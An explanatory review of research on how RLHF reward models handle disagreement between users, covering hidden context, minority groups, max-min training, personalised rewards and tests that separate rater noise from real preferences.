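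With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, but with more, the winner can differ from the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of users rank essay advice first, the grant second and interview advice third, while the other 40% rank the grant first, interview advice second and essay advice third. The grant wins with a Borda count of 0.7 to essay advice's 0.6, although most users prefer essay advice. The 60% could reverse this by pretending to prefer interview advice to the grant, which would lower the grant's count to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

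Hidden differences are harmless when people's values vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. Random lapses roughly meet this condition, but differences caused by a group that shares one strong concern do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from unlabelled comparisons, however many it has. They add that average value may not be a safe target, since it can favour the people with the most extreme preferences.

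One method gives each answer a range of possible scores and estimates r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. In a test of the method, half the comparisons judged helpfulness and half harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. In one version, r² was 0.53 for the combined data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the two halves separately, a sign that the combined data lacked information that affected the scores.

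Another version ranked answers by the low end of their range. This reduced the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards) for which the model preferred a harmful answer from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method protects people who strongly dislike an answer, but it would not help the low-income students, because the lowest value is 0 for the grant answer and 1 for essay advice.

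In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how unequal group sizes affect a single reward. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 2:1, the reward already predicts the minority's choices no better than chance. Average accuracy over users would not reveal this, because at 10:1 it would be 68.9%, slightly higher than the 68.6% for equal groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes the related point that a group loses influence when it is rare in the data, even if its members agree perfectly.

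### What real users have in common

Real users may disagree less sharply than these simulated groups. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* separates what they share from what they don't by writing user i's reward as

rᵢ(x, y) = e(x, y)·V(w̄ + δᵢ)

Here e(x, y) is the embedding of a prompt and answer, and the columns of V are the basis rewards. All users share the coefficients w̄, and δᵢ is user i's deviation from them. Coefficients can be negative, so one user can reward what another penalises. The learner applies separate regularisation penalties to w̄ and δᵢ.

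The personal parts did not improve accuracy on Community Alignment. Removing the penalty on them made no difference, so an overly strong penalty was not the cause. The personal parts also did not help the 37 users who had each made at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a user's own fitted reward predicted their held-out choices about as well as another user's fitted reward did.

The common part was much more informative. On one split of the data, it raised accuracy over the original reward model from 59.0% to 63.3% on PRISM and from 63.6% to 70.5% on Community Alignment. It was also stable across users. When the researchers divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted each separately, each half's common reward predicted the other half's choices almost as well as the other half's own reward did. But the common reward from PRISM was only 59.8% accurate on Community Alignment,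 worse than the original model. The shared preferences may therefore be specific to the people and prompts in one data set.

The researchers found no stable personal differences. Refitting from new starting points reproduced each user's reward, but these rewards were nearly identical to the shared reward.

A method that is too weak would also find no differences, so the researchers tested it by altering PRISM's embeddings to give two groups of users opposite preferences. They kept the number of comparisons per user realistic. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would probably have found a strong, simple disagreement in the real data, but it could have missed weaker or more complicated ones.

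A small minority could also have gone unnoticed. If personal weights improved accuracy by ten points for one user in fifty, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, about the size of the random variation between fits. A personal deviation also cannot express anything outside the shared basis.

### Training for the worst-served group

A company may still need one chatbot for everybody, even if it knows each group's reward. Chakraborty and colleagues propose training it to maximise

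min over groups u of E[rᵤ(x, y)]

minus the usual penalty for departing too far from the original model. Like PREC for robots, their method first sorts users into groups and fits a reward to each. During training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chatbot to please that group.

The max-min rule can leave the majority much worse off. Suppose one style of answer is worth 10 to the majority and 4 to the minority, and another is worth 5 to both. The rule picks the second, so each majority user loses 5 and each minority user gains 1, however small the minority is. The rule also compares reward levels between groups, which preference comparisons alone do not determine. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. The learner therefore needs a convention for setting the levels,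 such as giving the original model's answers an average score of zero in each group.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured no loss for the majority in their own tests. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's when judging by each group's preferences. Each pair lists the majority's figure first, then the minority's.

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 |
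|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With the max-min models, the minority gained 10 to 15 points over a single reward trained on 10:1 data. The max-min models seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, and there the minority gained only 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each percentage has a sampling error of about seven points. The simulated groups may also be tidier than real ones. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o simulated real participants and ranked four models after reading their conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, whereas participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

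Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the max-min approach works poorly when the worst-off group is also small, because that group's separate reward is estimated from too little data. In a replication, the group needed about a 20% share before it approached parity. *SharedRep-RLHF* keeps the max-min rule but builds each group's reward from a common basis, so that majority data helps to estimate the minority's reward.

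The test used school maths problems. Both groups of users wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed explanations. With perfect knowledge of both groups' rewards, the minority's score would be 0.415.

| Minority share of the data | Minority score, separate rewards | Minority score, common basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
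| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

In the maths task, the common basis helped the minority while it was small but did slight harm once the minority had enough data of its own. In a second task, with film reviews, the common basis helped at every minority share. The maths scores seem noisy, since with separate rewards the minority did worse at 5% than at 1%, despite having five times as much data. The scores also do not show what the majority lost.

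*APPA* (2026) compared ways of combining groups' rewards. Training on the lowest reward made the groups' results fairly equal, but the worst-off group did better under a rule that adjusted the groups' weights during training.

### Giving more weight to individuals who are hard to predict

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, applies a similar idea to individuals. It learns a reward basis and a starting set of coefficients from which one short training step should suit a new user. Its robust objective then multiplies each user's loss Lᵢ, the prediction error that remains after this step, by

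1 / (1 + exp(−(Lᵢ − τ)/γ))

The threshold τ is the median loss in the current batch of users, and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. The table shows accuracy for new users on PRISM.

| | All users | Worst-served 50% | Worst-served 20% | Worst-served 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the robust objective | 64.9% | 53.2% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
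| Without it | 64.5% | 52.7% | 43.5% | 37.2% |

The gains are tiny, but they did not lower average accuracy. When the researchers moved the threshold further, so that only the hardest tenth of users were above it, accuracy fell both overall and for the worst-served users.

The 38% accuracy may be largely due to choosing the worst users after seeing their results, even though it is below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Suppose the true accuracy were 65% for everyone. The worst tenth of users would still score about 37% by chance with ten test comparisons each, or about 43% with fifteen, and PRISM users have roughly ten to fifteen. A fairer test would identify the worst-served users from half of their test comparisons and measure accuracy on the other half. Annotators in TL;DR made thousands of comparisons each, so a low score there would be much less likely to be due to chance.

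### The case for pooling

Some apparent disagreement between users comes from individuals answering inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their original preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. These are rough estimates, since there were only 75 comparisons.

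If people's errors on the two occasions are independent, 68% agreement means that even a perfect model of each person could predict at most about 80% of their choices. Someone who picks their usual favourite with probability q repeats their earlier choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. The gap between a common reward's accuracy and 100% is a poor measure of how much people differ, because part of it comes from these errors.

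A few answers that go against the majority are weak evidence that someone belongs to a minority. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people want the opposite of everyone else, and everyone answers according to their real preference 80% of the time. After five relevant questions, 47 of the 50 will have mostly sided against the majority, and so will 55 of the other 950. More than half of these apparent dissenters share the majority's preference, so a learner that treated them all as dissenters would serve them worse overall than pooling would. With fifteen questions, only about four majority users would look like dissenters. Real comparisons are less informative than these questions because each one involves many preferences at once.

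The experiments on new users fit this argument. In *Reward Basis Decomposition*, personal weights were still 0.5 points less accurate than the common reward after fifty comparisons. *PRISM-X* invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 4.3 points above the original model, and one that also had a personal adjustment 5.8 points above it. Pooling therefore provided about three quarters of the gain, and the personal adjustment provided the rest. The personalised model kept a clear advantage over the original after the researchers adjusted for people's preference for longer answers.

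Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising anything. When a PRISM participant rated nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in a fifth of cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is too inconsistent to justify a personal reward for greetings.

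But discarding inconsistent raters could remove a minority's views. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied ratings of how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the discarded ratings may have been careless, but others may have come from people who consider fewer things harmful. It is also easier to be consistent when rating nearly everything as extremely harmful.

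### Tests that separate noise from intent

Several tests can show whether an unusual choice reflects what a person wants.

| Test | Result that suggests a real preference | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again later | The person makes the same choice | They remember their answer, or have changed their mind |
| Reword the question or swap the order of the answers | The person makes the same choice | They misread the question in the same way each time |
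| Predict held-out choices | Their own weights do better than the common reward and other users' weights | The features leave out what they care about |
| Refit on a separate half of their answers | Their deviation from the common reward is similar | There are too few answers to fit twice |
| Ask what they want | Their statement matches their choices | They don't know what drives their choices |

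Repeating questions is the most direct check, and it needs no reward model. It works best on clear-cut comparisons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated moral scenarios and found that people's answers were less stable on harder scenarios, where participants also agreed less with one another. A single answer may therefore be least reliable on the questions that divide people most.

Two people who each answer consistently but differently do not necessarily disagree about values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters asked which answer is more "helpful". One takes this to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass every repetition test, but the remedy may be to clarify the question rather than use two rewards.

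Stated preferences offer an independent check, if researchers measure them well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they rated answers. People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on automatic text measures of the same quality. A researcher who used only the text measures could have dismissed those priorities as noise.

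It is harder to establish that preferences stay stable over years. When *PRISM-X* showed returning participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited them when given the chance. Agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than making the same choice again, so a stronger test would repeat the original comparisons after a long interval, with enough questions about the disputed preference to tell a lasting change of mind from an inconsistent answer.
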